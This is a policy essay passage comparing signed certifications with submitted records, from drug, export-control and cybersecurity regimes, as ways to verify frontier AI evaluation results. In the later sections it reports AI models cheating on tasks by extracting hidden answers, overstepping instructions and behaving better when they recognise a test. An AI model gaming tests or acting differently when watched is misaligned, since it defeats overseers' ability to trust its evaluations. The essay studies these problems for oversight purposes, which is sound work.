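The FDA's review relies on advance plans, standard data formats and specialist reviewers, as well as the power to refuse. The plans show reviewers what should be in the file. A regulator could use a developer's list of AI tests in the same way if it received the list before the tests began. Standard formats let a statistician rerun an analysis without first spending weeks working out what each column means. Applicants help pay for the reviewers through fees, which exceed $4 million for a new drug application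 that includes clinical data.

ClinicalTrials.gov has two of these features, since researchers must register their plans and report results in fixed tables. Anyone can check whether a trial's results are overdue, as DeVito and colleagues did for thousands of trials. But no official has to read the results before anything else can happen, and a sponsor that posts nothing loses very little. Likewise, under the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, a developer can release its model without waiting for a regulator to approve the evidence.

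Approval gives the regulator the evidence, but it doesn't make the company's other statements honest. In the antidepressant trials and Study 329, the FDA had the unfavorable results while doctors were reading favorable articles. An AI developer could likewise give a regulator its complete test records and publish a misleading system card. The FDA partly solves this by publishing its reviews of approved drugs online, and researchers used them to find what the journals had left out.

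## Export-control and cybersecurity certifications

The FDA can refuse to approve a drug until it has seen the data. US officials who license exports or buy software have usually seen much less, often little more than a signed statement from the company. Some agencies began to ask for evidence after inspectors and hackers exposed the weakness of such statements. Since 2025, the federal government has withdrawn or suspended several of those demands.

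### Promises about where exports go

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. An exporter that applies for a license certifies that its application is true. For many sales it also needs an end-user statement, in which the foreign buyer says what the goods are for and promises not to pass them on without permission. Exporters must keep their records for five years. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and BIS can impose civil penalties without a criminal conviction.

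A buyer's promise is weak evidence because it concerns the future and because US courts often can't reach the buyer. In December 2023 the House Foreign Affairs Committee complained that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved most requests to send controlled technology to Chinese companies, even though those companies would probably break their promises not to share it with China's defense industry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025).

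The exporter is easier to punish but may know little about the buyer. US export rules therefore treat an exporter who is aware that something is highly probable as knowing it, and officials can infer that awareness if the exporter deliberately avoided the facts. BIS lists a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers as an example of a warning sign. An exporter who ships them anyway can't use the baker's signed statement as a defense.

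U.S. export rules generally treat showing controlled designs to a foreign employee in the United States as an export to the employee's home country. Since 2011, employers seeking H-1B and some other work visas have had to certify on Form I-129 either that they need no export license for the technology the worker will see, or that they need one and will keep the technology from the worker until they have it. The employer signs the form under penalty of perjury but doesn't have to attach the analysis behind its answer. The question probably makes some employers look up rules they would have overlooked, but an immigration officer can't tell from the answer whether the employer studied the rules or guessed.

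### What inspectors find abroad

BIS tests buyers' promises with end-use checks, in which an official visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and how the buyer uses them. BIS rates a check "unfavorable" if there are signs of a violation and "unverified" if the official couldn't complete it, for example because the company wouldn't cooperate or had no office at its address.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) gives the results of checks that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus, in the two fiscal years around the invasion of Ukraine:

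| Fiscal year | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both | 544 | 38 | 94 | 676 |

About one visit in five failed to confirm what the buyer had promised, though only 6% found signs of a violation. BIS chooses shipments that look risky, so these figures don't show how often buyers lie in general. The State Department runs a similar program for weapons exports. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*, more than a third of the cases the department closed in fiscal 2024 were unfavorable, and the share was a little lower the next year.

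The inspector general calculates that BIS checks less than 1% of the items exported each year. BIS replied that this comparison is unfair because most American exports, such as farm products, fall outside its authority or pose little danger. It also said it had only 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad. Both points are reasonable, but the audit also found problems with how BIS chose which shipments to check. One specialist reviewed the past 12 months of shipments and another went back five years, and they searched millions of records largely by hand.

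BIS also did too little with what its inspectors learned. Of the 157 checks the auditors examined, 111 lacked supporting records in the central system. For seven of them, staff couldn't find even the inspector's trip report. After the 94 unverified checks, staff never put 15 of the companies on the bureau's watch list and added another 19 only after the auditors asked, so a buyer could avoid an inspector and still have its next license application treated like any other.

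BIS accepted most of the auditors' recommendations but refused to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, because it feared that a target would make staff rush. The bureau's funding roughly doubled from 2013 to 2024, according to GAO, which audits the government for Congress.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 on-site checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, which doesn't include the number that went badly. Inspectors made only 54 of these checks before the goods shipped. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, or roughly 565 for every pre-shipment check. BIS therefore relies on paperwork in nearly every case to decide whether goods can leave the country, and an inspector who later finds an empty office can't bring them back.

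The same report shows that actual punishments can fall far below the maximum. One man convicted of filing false export documents for a stolen-car smuggling ring received six months of home confinement, two years of probation and a $4,000 fine. Companies can pay far more. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, agreed in 2025 to pay a $95 million penalty for sales to restricted Chinese organizations.

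### What exporters of AI chips must certify

In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began considering license applications to export AI chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 to China. Previously, its default was to deny such applications. To qualify, an exporter must provide a long certification and support parts of it with data (Federal Register, 2026).

The exporter must show that the sales won't delay orders from US customers and that the total computing power of the chips it sends to China and Macau won't exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers in the same product. It must also confirm that the chips aren't for a military user, describe how the buyer screens its own customers, and list any customers in China and seven other places who will use the chips remotely. Before each shipment, an independent US laboratory must test a sample it picked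 itself and certify the chips' performance. The laboratory can have no stake in the deal beyond its fee, and BIS can disqualify it at any time.

BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, so they are far more than bare signatures. However, the evidence is strongest on chip speed, which matters less than who uses the chip. A laboratory can confirm that a chip is no faster than the exporter claimed, but BIS still depends largely on what the Chinese buyer tells the exporter about who will rent time on it next year.

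Smugglers have exploited this gap. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, including H200s. According to the Justice Department, he and others falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. In a larger case that is still open, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. In such a scheme, the servers are genuine and only the stated customer is false, so nobody has to deceive a testing laboratory.

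### Defense contractors who grade themselves

American defense contractors hold designs and other sensitive information that foreign hackers want. The Pentagon gave contractors that handle such information until the end of 2017 to adopt a standard set of 110 security measures, but in practice it mostly trusted them to do it. When the Pentagon's inspector general audited ten contractors in 2019, it found that they had not consistently put the measures in place. Some lacked basics such as strong passwords or multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Contracting officials had no process for checking compliance before they awarded the work.

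From late 2020, contractors had to report a score between −203 and 110. A score is easier to check than a general promise, but contractors still calculated it themselves. In January 2021 a Massachusetts contractor, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its true score was −142. MORSECORP didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government had served it with a subpoena.

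The case came from a whistleblower, under the False Claims Act. This law lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf when someone cheats it, and they normally receive 15% to 30% of whatever the government recovers. Other contractors have settled similar claims:

| Organization | Year | Settlement | Whistleblowers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | $9 million | $2.61 million |
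| Penn State University | 2024 | $1.25 million | $250,000 |
| MORSECORP | 2025 | $4.6 million | $851,000 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | $8.4 million | $1.51 million |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | 2025 | $875,000 | $201,250 |

The False Claims Act avoids one of the main weaknesses of criminal penalties for false certificates, because a defendant "knows" a claim is false if it acts in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. An executive who avoids learning about the −142 score is therefore not protected. The government also needs to meet only the civil standard of proof, and can recover up to three times its loss.

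In the Aerojet case, the company's former head of cybersecurity alleged that he refused to sign documents saying that the company complied, and that it later fired him. The request for a signature brought a disagreement into the open, as supporters of sub-certification hope it will. But he might have kept quiet without a law that protected him from retaliation and offered him a share of any money recovered.

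The settlements don't indicate how many false scores went unreported. They are also small for the largest contractors. Raytheon's settlement equaled about an hour's revenue for its parent company, RTX.

### Outside assessors, then a pause

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in response to unreliable self-assessment. Companies with less sensitive information could still assess themselves, but many of the others would need an accredited outside assessor, and government assessors would examine those with the most sensitive work. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) bars covered contractors from winning a contract unless they have passed an assessment and affirmed that they still comply.

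A senior official responsible for the company's compliance makes this affirmation, according to the Supplier Performance Risk System's *Affirming Official (AO) for CMMC Tutorial*. The official must affirm every year, while outside assessors come only every three years. Coalfire Federal's *Increased Risk During Annual Affirmations* (2026) warns that the False Claims Act applies to the affirmation and that few contractors have internal processes good enough to support it. Coalfire sells compliance services, so it has a reason to sound alarmed, but its legal point is sound. The assessor establishes that the measures existed on the day of the visit, and the official is accountable for them during the two or three years between visits.

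Self-assessments under the Pentagon's CMMC program began to appear in contracts in November 2025, and outside assessments were due a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase and began a 60-day review of the whole program. It also told officials to remove outside assessments from bids and existing contracts, Byte Back (2026) reports.

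The Pentagon suspended CMMC phase 2 mainly because of cost. Government research suggested that the requirement would drive many companies out of defense work, and one estimate put the cost to small businesses at more than $7 billion, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) also cites a shortage of assessors. Officials said they weren't lowering security standards, and contractors must still follow the same rules. But during the suspension, contracting officials can ask only for self-assessments, the method MORSECORP used to report a score of 104, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *CMMC Phase 2 a Pause Not a Pass* (2026).

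MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which most respondents already had the outside certification or were still working toward it. Redspin, which ran the survey, performs certification assessments, so its respondents may be keener on certification than the average contractor.

### A form for software makers

In 2020 Russian hackers got into several federal agencies by hiding malicious code in an update from software company SolarWinds. President Biden responded in May 2021 with an order on software security. Under a 2022 memo from the White House budget office, agencies could use most new commercial software only if the maker attested to following secure practices. Self-attestation was the minimum, and agencies could demand an outside assessment for critical products, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Announces Requirements for Ensuring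 the Integrity of Software* (2022).

The government published the common form in March 2024. Earlier drafts required a company's chief executive or chief operating officer to sign, but the final form also accepted a designated employee, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form*. The text is still available in GSA's *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024), the version used by the government's main purchasing agency. The signer attests, "to the best of my knowledge", that the company consistently follows the listed practices, and a willfully false answer could be a crime. Some of the practices, such as multifactor authentication, are easy to check, while others are loosely worded, such as tracking the origin of code "to the greatest extent feasible".

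A company could attach an approved outside assessment to the form instead of signing it. A company that couldn't truthfully attest could list the practices it lacked and submit a plan to adopt them. The government estimated that the form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete.

Four days before leaving office, Biden signed the White House order *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), which aimed to back the attestations with evidence. It stated that some suppliers had promised to follow security practices and then failed to fix well-known flaws. Companies would have had to submit "artifacts", or records of what they had actually done, to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA would have checked a sample of the attestations against these records, and the government would have published the results by company and product.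 The order encouraged officials to refer failures to the attorney general.

President Trump deleted these provisions in June 2025, before they had produced any results. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Reprioritizes Cybersecurity Efforts to Protect America* (2025) called them "unproven and burdensome" and said they favored compliance checklists over real investment in security. The original form remained mandatory for another seven months, until the Office of Management and Budget's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (M-26-05, 2026) ended that requirement for much the same reasons. It added that the old policy had ignored insecure hardware and kept agencies from setting requirements that fit their own needs. Agencies may still use the form and may write contracts that let them request a list of a product's components.

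The complaint about checklists is partly justified. A software maker can follow every practice on the form and still ship a dangerous flaw, and an agency that runs a payroll system doesn't need the same assurance as one that runs air traffic control. "Unproven" is accurate too, because nobody had shown that the attestations made software safer. But the deleted checks were the government's best chance of finding out whether the attestations were true.

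### Two signatures in New York

New York's Department of Financial Services regulates banks, insurers and other financial companies in the state. Its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, has required companies to certify their compliance every year since 2018. Originally, a single senior officer or the board could sign the certification. Under amendments made in 2023, both the highest-ranking executive and the head of information security must sign it by 15 April each year.

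The signers can either certify that the company materially complied with the regulation during the previous year or sign an acknowledgment that it did not, stating which requirements it missed and when it will meet them. A certification must rest on data and documents sufficient to demonstrate compliance, which the company must keep for five years in case the department asks for them. The state therefore receives only a short filing, but the signers know that an examiner can request the records supporting it.

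Whether honest officers use the acknowledgment depends on how the department treats them afterwards. Companies that admitted weak controls under Sarbanes–Oxley often fared worse than those that kept quiet, and an officer in New York could reasonably fear the same outcome.

The department has penalized companies for false certifications. Residential Mortgage Services certified its compliance for 2019. In 2020 the department's examiners discovered that an intruder had broken into an employee's email account in 2019, and that the company had neither reported the breach nor properly investigated whose data the intruder could see. The company paid $1.5 million. The cruise company Carnival, which held a state license to sell insurance, paid $5 million in 2022 after four security incidents. The department found that Carnival had improperly certified its compliance three years in a row and had lacked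 multifactor authentication for part of that time.

In these cases the department only had to show that the company hadn't met the requirements it said it had met. It didn't have to prove that an executive had lied, which made the cases easier to win, but the companies paid the penalties, not the people who signed. The office that will oversee frontier developers under the RAISE Act belongs to the same department, so its staff will have colleagues with years of experience checking certifications against company records.

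### When a signature was enough

New York's cybersecurity certification comes closest to making a signed statement effective with little routine disclosure. The statement covers the company's own conduct over a completed year, much of it is specific enough to check, and examiners from an agency that can revoke the company's license may check it. Export promises lack most of these advantages because they concern what someone else will do in another country, and BIS has about a dozen people abroad to check them.

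Governments usually asked for more evidence of compliance after a failure they couldn't ignore, such as the SolarWinds attack or the Pentagon's 2019 audit. They asked for less when the costs became visible before the benefits. A small manufacturer can say what an assessment will cost, but nobody can identify the break-in it prevented. Politics also mattered, because a new administration had little reason to defend its predecessor's software rules.

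When the federal government cut back, it removed supporting evidence before signed statements. It dropped the artifacts seven months before the attestation form, and the Pentagon suspended outside assessments while keeping self-assessments. A signature takes a few hours and few officials, so it is easy to keep even after the checks that made it credible are gone.

The cost argument is weaker for frontier AI. CMMC covers many small suppliers, some of which might give up defense work over the price of an assessment. There are few large frontier developers, and the price of an audit is unlikely to drive any of them out of business. But the shortage of qualified assessors is likely to be worse, because people who test frontier models have no equivalent of the settled list of 110 measures that CMMC assessors use.

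## What each tool would require of an evaluation result

Because there is no settled list of measures to check, a law on frontier AI would have to specify what an officer must attest about a test result and which records must support that statement. A hypothetical case shows why these details matter.

### Six runs and one published score

Suppose a developer tests a new model with 200 questions about growing and handling dangerous viruses. The developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards if the model answers at least 25% of them correctly. The testers run the test six times, each time trying harder to elicit the model's full ability.

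| Run | Elicitation | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain questions | 24 | 12% |
| 2 | Careful prompting | 32 | 16% |
| 3 | Careful prompting and web search | 38 | 19% |
| 4 | Search and coding tools | 46 | 23% |
| 5 | Same tools, ten attempts per question | 56 | 28% |
| 6 | Same tools, one attempt, refusal training removed | 62 | 31% |

The developer publishes 12% and releases the model without the extra safeguards. The six runs average 21.5%, so publishing the average would also have kept the result under the limit.

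The developer's managers may have reasons they sincerely believe. Most customers ask plain questions, as in run 1. Run 5 counts a question as correct if any of the ten answers is right, and a novice wouldn't know which answer to trust. But the objection to run 5 doesn't apply to run 6. And unlike most customers, someone trying to build a weapon would use web search and look for ways around refusals.

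A framework can settle some of this in advance. Stelling and colleagues quote one that promises elicitation strong enough to "avoid underestimating model capabilities", which would rule out relying on run 1. They still gave that framework only 50% on this point, because it didn't explain why its methods would match a real attacker's efforts.

### What the officer could sign

An officer could truthfully attest that "on 3 March the model answered 24 of 200 questions correctly", but not that "in our tests the model stayed below the 25% limit", because runs 5 and 6 went over it.

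The narrow statement is still a misrepresentation if the company presents it as the result of its testing, since readers will assume that the other runs were similar. A law that covered misleading omissions, as the Sarbanes–Oxley certification does, would make it risky to sign. But a prosecutor might have to prove that the officer knew about the other five runs. It would be better to make her account for them:

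1. The attached register lists every run of this test on this model and its earlier versions, including runs that staff stopped, excluded or rescored.
2. The highest score was 31%, in run 6. We know of no method, including any we use in our own products or research, that is likely to raise it substantially.
3. We tested the version identified in the register. The version we are releasing differs from it in the ways listed there.
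4. The register describes every problem known to the testing team that could make the scores misleading, and any disagreement within the team about what they mean.
5. The highest score is above the 25% limit, and we have applied the extra safeguards that our framework requires.

With the first clause in place, the company can't use a carefully worded sentence about one run to conceal five. The law would have to define a run, because a tester who tries 15 of the questions may not think of that as one. It could count any use of the test's questions on the model as a run.

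The second clause is the hardest to sign because nobody can swear that 31% is the most the model could ever score. The clause therefore covers only what the company knows, but it would still catch a developer that tested with weak tools while selling stronger ones.

The fifth clause is simple only because this framework contains a single number. In practice, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model does not reach the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but adds, "We hold this judgment with some uncertainty." An officer could sign a sentence like that, and a prosecutor would have little to disprove. A developer can also add safeguards without settling whether its model crosses a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all did so in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that new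 models would help someone make biological weapons.

### The records behind the score

If the law relied on disclosure, the developer would have to submit enough for a reader to find runs 2 to 6 and understand why they differ from run 1.

| Record | What a reviewer could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Run log | That there were six runs, with their dates, model versions and scores |
| Transcripts | Why run 1 scored so low, for example because the model refused many questions |
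| Scoring code | Whether a refusal counted as a wrong answer |
| Test plan | Which run the team had intended to compare with the limit |
| Excluded runs | What the team dropped, and its reasons |

Suppose the transcripts of run 1 contain 90 refusals. The model then got 24 of the 110 questions it tried, or 22%, so the published 12% mostly reflects how often it refused. Scoring rules can also lower a result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, notes that a rigid answer key may reject a correct answer given in different units. It also cites evidence that AI models used as graders favor models from their own family.

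How evaluators count problematic runs can matter even more. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, often estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) got a time horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

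METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. Someone who published only the 11.3-hour figure could have truthfully said that METR's standard method produced it.

Such choices don't always matter so much. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. The estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes when METR excluded seven faulty tasks, and to 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted cheating as success. In preliminary runs with OpenAI's own Codex tools, it fell below an hour. METR judged that none of these differences affected its conclusions about risk, but readers could reach the same view only because METR had reported the alternatives.

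### What a reviewer can redo

The easiest check is to rescore the saved transcripts. A reviewer who has the scoring code should get the same 24 correct answers for run 1, or nearly the same if an AI model did the grading.

Rerunning the questions is less exact, because the model's answers vary. If the model has a 31% chance of getting each question right, a new run of 200 questions will usually score between 25% and 37%. If a reviewer repeats run 6 and gets 27%, that doesn't show that anyone lied. But a gap between 12% and 31% is far too large to be due to chance.

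Some tests are impossible to repeat. The developer may have deleted an early version of the model, and McCaslin and colleagues note that even a detailed report may not let outsiders replicate results that depend on private models, tools or questions. Other tests are expensive to repeat. METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max process up to 32 million tokens (pieces of text) in each attempt at a task. A law could require developers to keep a copy of every version they test, as California already requires them to keep unredacted documents. Even then, a reviewer couldn't recreate the discussion in which the team chose to publish run 1, so the file should also include notes of that discussion.

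### Plans filed before the first run

A developer can also mislead people by running the same test six times and publishing only the lowest score. Suppose a model must score below 25% to pass, but it has a 27% chance of getting each question right. A single run of 200 questions then has about a 24% chance of producing a passing score. With six runs, the chance of getting at least one passing score is about 80%.

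Companies have done something similar to make their models look more capable. McCaslin and colleagues cite research which found that some companies had tested several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, and they warn that the same could happen with safety tests.

Advance registration, which drug regulators use, would remove much of this freedom. The plan for the virus test would name the model version, the tools, the number of runs, the grounds for excluding a run and the score the company would compare with its limit. Testers may think of a better method halfway through, so the plan should allow extra runs if the log records them.

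*STREAM* assesses whether a company has stated which results would overturn its conclusions, and whether it registered them in advance. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends that developers publicly register results that would indicate a substantial rise in risk. These results would be only a guide, because the science is unsettled, but registering them would make it harder for the company to move the limit after seeing the score.

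Registration doesn't stop a company from trying the test in secret, seeing that the model will pass an easy version, and then filing a plan for that version. So the run log also has to cover the time before the plan is filed.

### Logs that nobody can quietly edit

In a tamper-evident log, each new entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it. If someone later deletes run 6 or changes its score, the fingerprints no longer match. The company could still rebuild the entire log, so it should regularly send the latest fingerprint to a regulator or auditor. This is one of the least burdensome safeguards because the fingerprint reveals nothing about the test.

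The log can't reveal a run that nobody entered, so a reviewer would still have to compare it with the company's computing records.

Even a company that wants a complete list can miss something. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the following month, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

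An officer who had certified in July that the list was complete would have been honestly mistaken. Anthropic found the error while preparing records for an outsider, which is some evidence that disclosure improves a company's record-keeping even before outsiders read the records.

### What OpenAI assured METR

METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 relied partly on attestation. METR tested the model and examined its reasoning, but it also needed to know whether anything in OpenAI's training or internal results made those tests misleading. It asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". The answers increased METR's confidence in the measurements, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

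The public report left out the checklist's exact wording, so readers couldn't judge how much OpenAI had promised. METR's Lucas Sato confirmed the omission in an online comment and said that the redactions had not affected the conclusions.

According to METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, that it knew of no evidence that would "directly contradict" METR's core results, and that it had shared any elicitation methods known to improve performance drastically. METR said it had not independently verified these assurances and was assuming they were true.

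Suppose METR had tested the virus model and got 14%. The developer could have argued that run 6 didn't "directly contradict" this result, because the run used different methods. It would have had more trouble justifying the assurance about elicitation, because its own testers had more than doubled the score. A vague promise about contradictory evidence is therefore less useful than a specific one about methods.

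When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to the model's full reasoning and to a version without some of its safeguards. But OpenAI reviewed the report before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### What published reports leave out

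*STREAM* would have made the 12% difficult to publish by itself. It calls for the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods, the number of runs, typical and highest scores, results under other conditions, and notable disagreements over what the results mean. But it is voluntary, and it covers reporting rather than test quality, so a badly designed test can satisfy it.

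*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared developers' reports with this standard. The reports varied widely, and some recommended details appeared in none of them. Many gave basic information about elicitation, but often too little to tell whether better methods would have raised the score. Some details could help attackers or competitors, and the study suggests giving those to an independent third party.

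The problem extends beyond dangerous abilities and beyond companies. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 101,843 results for 5,816 models and found systematic gaps in reporting. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic tests, notes that technical settings, such as the amount of randomness in a model's answers, can change how leading models rank. University researchers with no product to sell also leave these settings out, so a missing setting doesn't prove bad faith.

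Without the records, critics often can't get beyond an allegation. Anthropic reported that in 43% of the transcripts from one set of behavior tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. In November 2026, a writer called cheema alleged in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the model's system card gives almost no information about how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. This is one critic's reading of the card, and it doesn't show that Anthropic hid a worse result.

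The same caution applies to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report quotes essentially none of the agents' reasoning, while METR's report on the same attack does quote it. OpenAI's summary may be fair, but readers can't check it against the original words.

### Cars that recognized the test

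A developer can disclose every record and still mislead people if the test itself is misleading. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a warning to the AI industry.

Software in Volkswagen's cars detected laboratory tests from clues such as steering wheel position, and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements they had taken with portable equipment while driving on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, though the same car had passed in a California regulator's laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before admitting the deception in September 2015.

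More laboratory data wouldn't have exposed the software, because the readings were genuine. Requiring a signature could in principle have helped more, since some Volkswagen engineers knew exactly what the software did. But US rules did require Volkswagen to declare any software that weakened the pollution controls, and the company left this software out of its applications.

### Models that recognize the test

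An AI model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use without anyone planning it. In that case nobody at the company is lying, and the officer can sign the attestation in good faith.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, investigated why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions in an earlier test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that newer Anthropic models overstepped much less often in simulated tasks. But they were also more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, so the institute couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

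In the same investigation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fake. The institute left that model out of part of its analysis.

The closest parallel to Volkswagen comes from an informal experiment. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line only reduced the previous version's cheating from 57% to 53%. The result needs testing in a larger experiment, since the work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative.

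Reviewers can use transcripts to count how often a model's written reasoning mentions the test, but transcripts help less when the model reacts to the test without writing about it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such unwritten awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes. An officer could disclose this limitation under the fourth clause of the draft certificate, but she couldn't say how much the awareness had lowered the scores.

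The equivalent of a road test would be to watch models in ordinary use, or to build tests that the model can't tell from ordinary use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports some success with the second approach. None of the models tested could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real use. That was in April 2026, and the October findings suggest newer models may be better at telling the two apart. No developer can run a road test of whether strangers would use its model to make a weapon.

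When a model is aware that it is being tested, reassuring results need more support, but bad behavior can still be informative. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

### Can behavioral tests support the claims at all?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) generalize this problem in a May position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They claim that laws and policies increasingly call for evidence that a model lacks traits such as hidden objectives or the ability to cause a catastrophe. But behavioral tests record only what a model does. A model that hides a trait during the test leaves the same record as a model without it, so no number of good results can prove that the trait is absent.

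They accept that behavioral tests can show that a model has an ability. In the six-run example, the 31% score shows that the model can answer many of the questions. If all six runs had scored 12%, the company would have had good evidence about those six methods but much weaker evidence about the model's limits.

Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, agreements and company policies. In the seven they examined most closely, independent testers never had all the access they seemed to need to produce the required evidence. They acknowledge that these ratings involve judgment and that they checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text. They put California's SB 53 in their worst category, although it doesn't require anyone to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. So part of the gap is between what tests can show and what readers assume they show, and careful wording could narrow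 that part.

Aviation and medicine also rely on tests that give probabilities rather than proof. Seth and Sankarapu agree that such tests are enough for many narrow claims, including bounds on specific abilities. But they argue that aircraft fail in comparatively well-understood ways, within limits set by physics, while nobody yet knows the equivalent limits for frontier AI.

The proposed remedy is to add evidence from inside the model. One method is a probe, a simple detector trained on the model's internal activity. In one cited study, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Testers would also switch off parts of the model to see whether its behavior changed, and compare the model before and after safety training. In the proposed pilot, an independent body would set the pass marks in advance. An outside team would repeat the tests on secure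 hardware and log any deviations, and the results would be published even if the model failed.

Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that a probe might detect something that merely accompanies deception. Regulators would then be replacing one fragile kind of evidence with another that looks more scientific. They reply that three different methods are less likely to agree by accident. They also concede that secure hardware can't yet run the full set of tests on the largest models, and that regulators should ask developers for narrower claims if the pilot fails.

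An officer can already sign the narrower claim that "in the registered runs, the model did not exceed the limit" and state how often the transcripts show it suspecting a test, but she has no comparable basis for signing that the model is incapable of helping.

### What each tool would catch

| What went wrong | Detailed certificate | Submitted records |
|---|---|---|
| The company invented its score | The officer has to lie outright | The transcripts contradict the score |
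| It published the mildest of six runs | The officer has to list the others or lie | The run log and test plan expose the choice |
| It tested one version and released another | The officer has to describe the differences | A reviewer can compare the versions |
| Staff left a run out of the log | Works only if someone tells the officer | Computing records may reveal it |
| Testers used weak elicitation by mistake | Little help, because the officer is sincere | An expert may notice and try stronger methods |
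| The model behaved better because it recognized the test | Little help unless staff knew | Transcripts help only if the model mentioned it |

The certificate is most useful against selective reporting, but only if it refers to the register. If the officer signs only for the published number, the company can choose run 1 without anyone lying. The records are better at exposing weak elicitation, but only to a reader with the skill to recognize it and access to the model. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures rather than only check those the company selected.

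The two tools help each other most when a run is missing from the log. The engineer who ran it may be the only person who knows about it, and its computing record may look like any other job until someone explains it. If that engineer has to sign that the log is complete, and knows that a reviewer will compare it with the computing records, leaving the run out becomes much riskier. If a model recognizes the test, both tools need support from tests run under conditions that the model can't tell apart from ordinary use.

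## What each tool would require of a safety case

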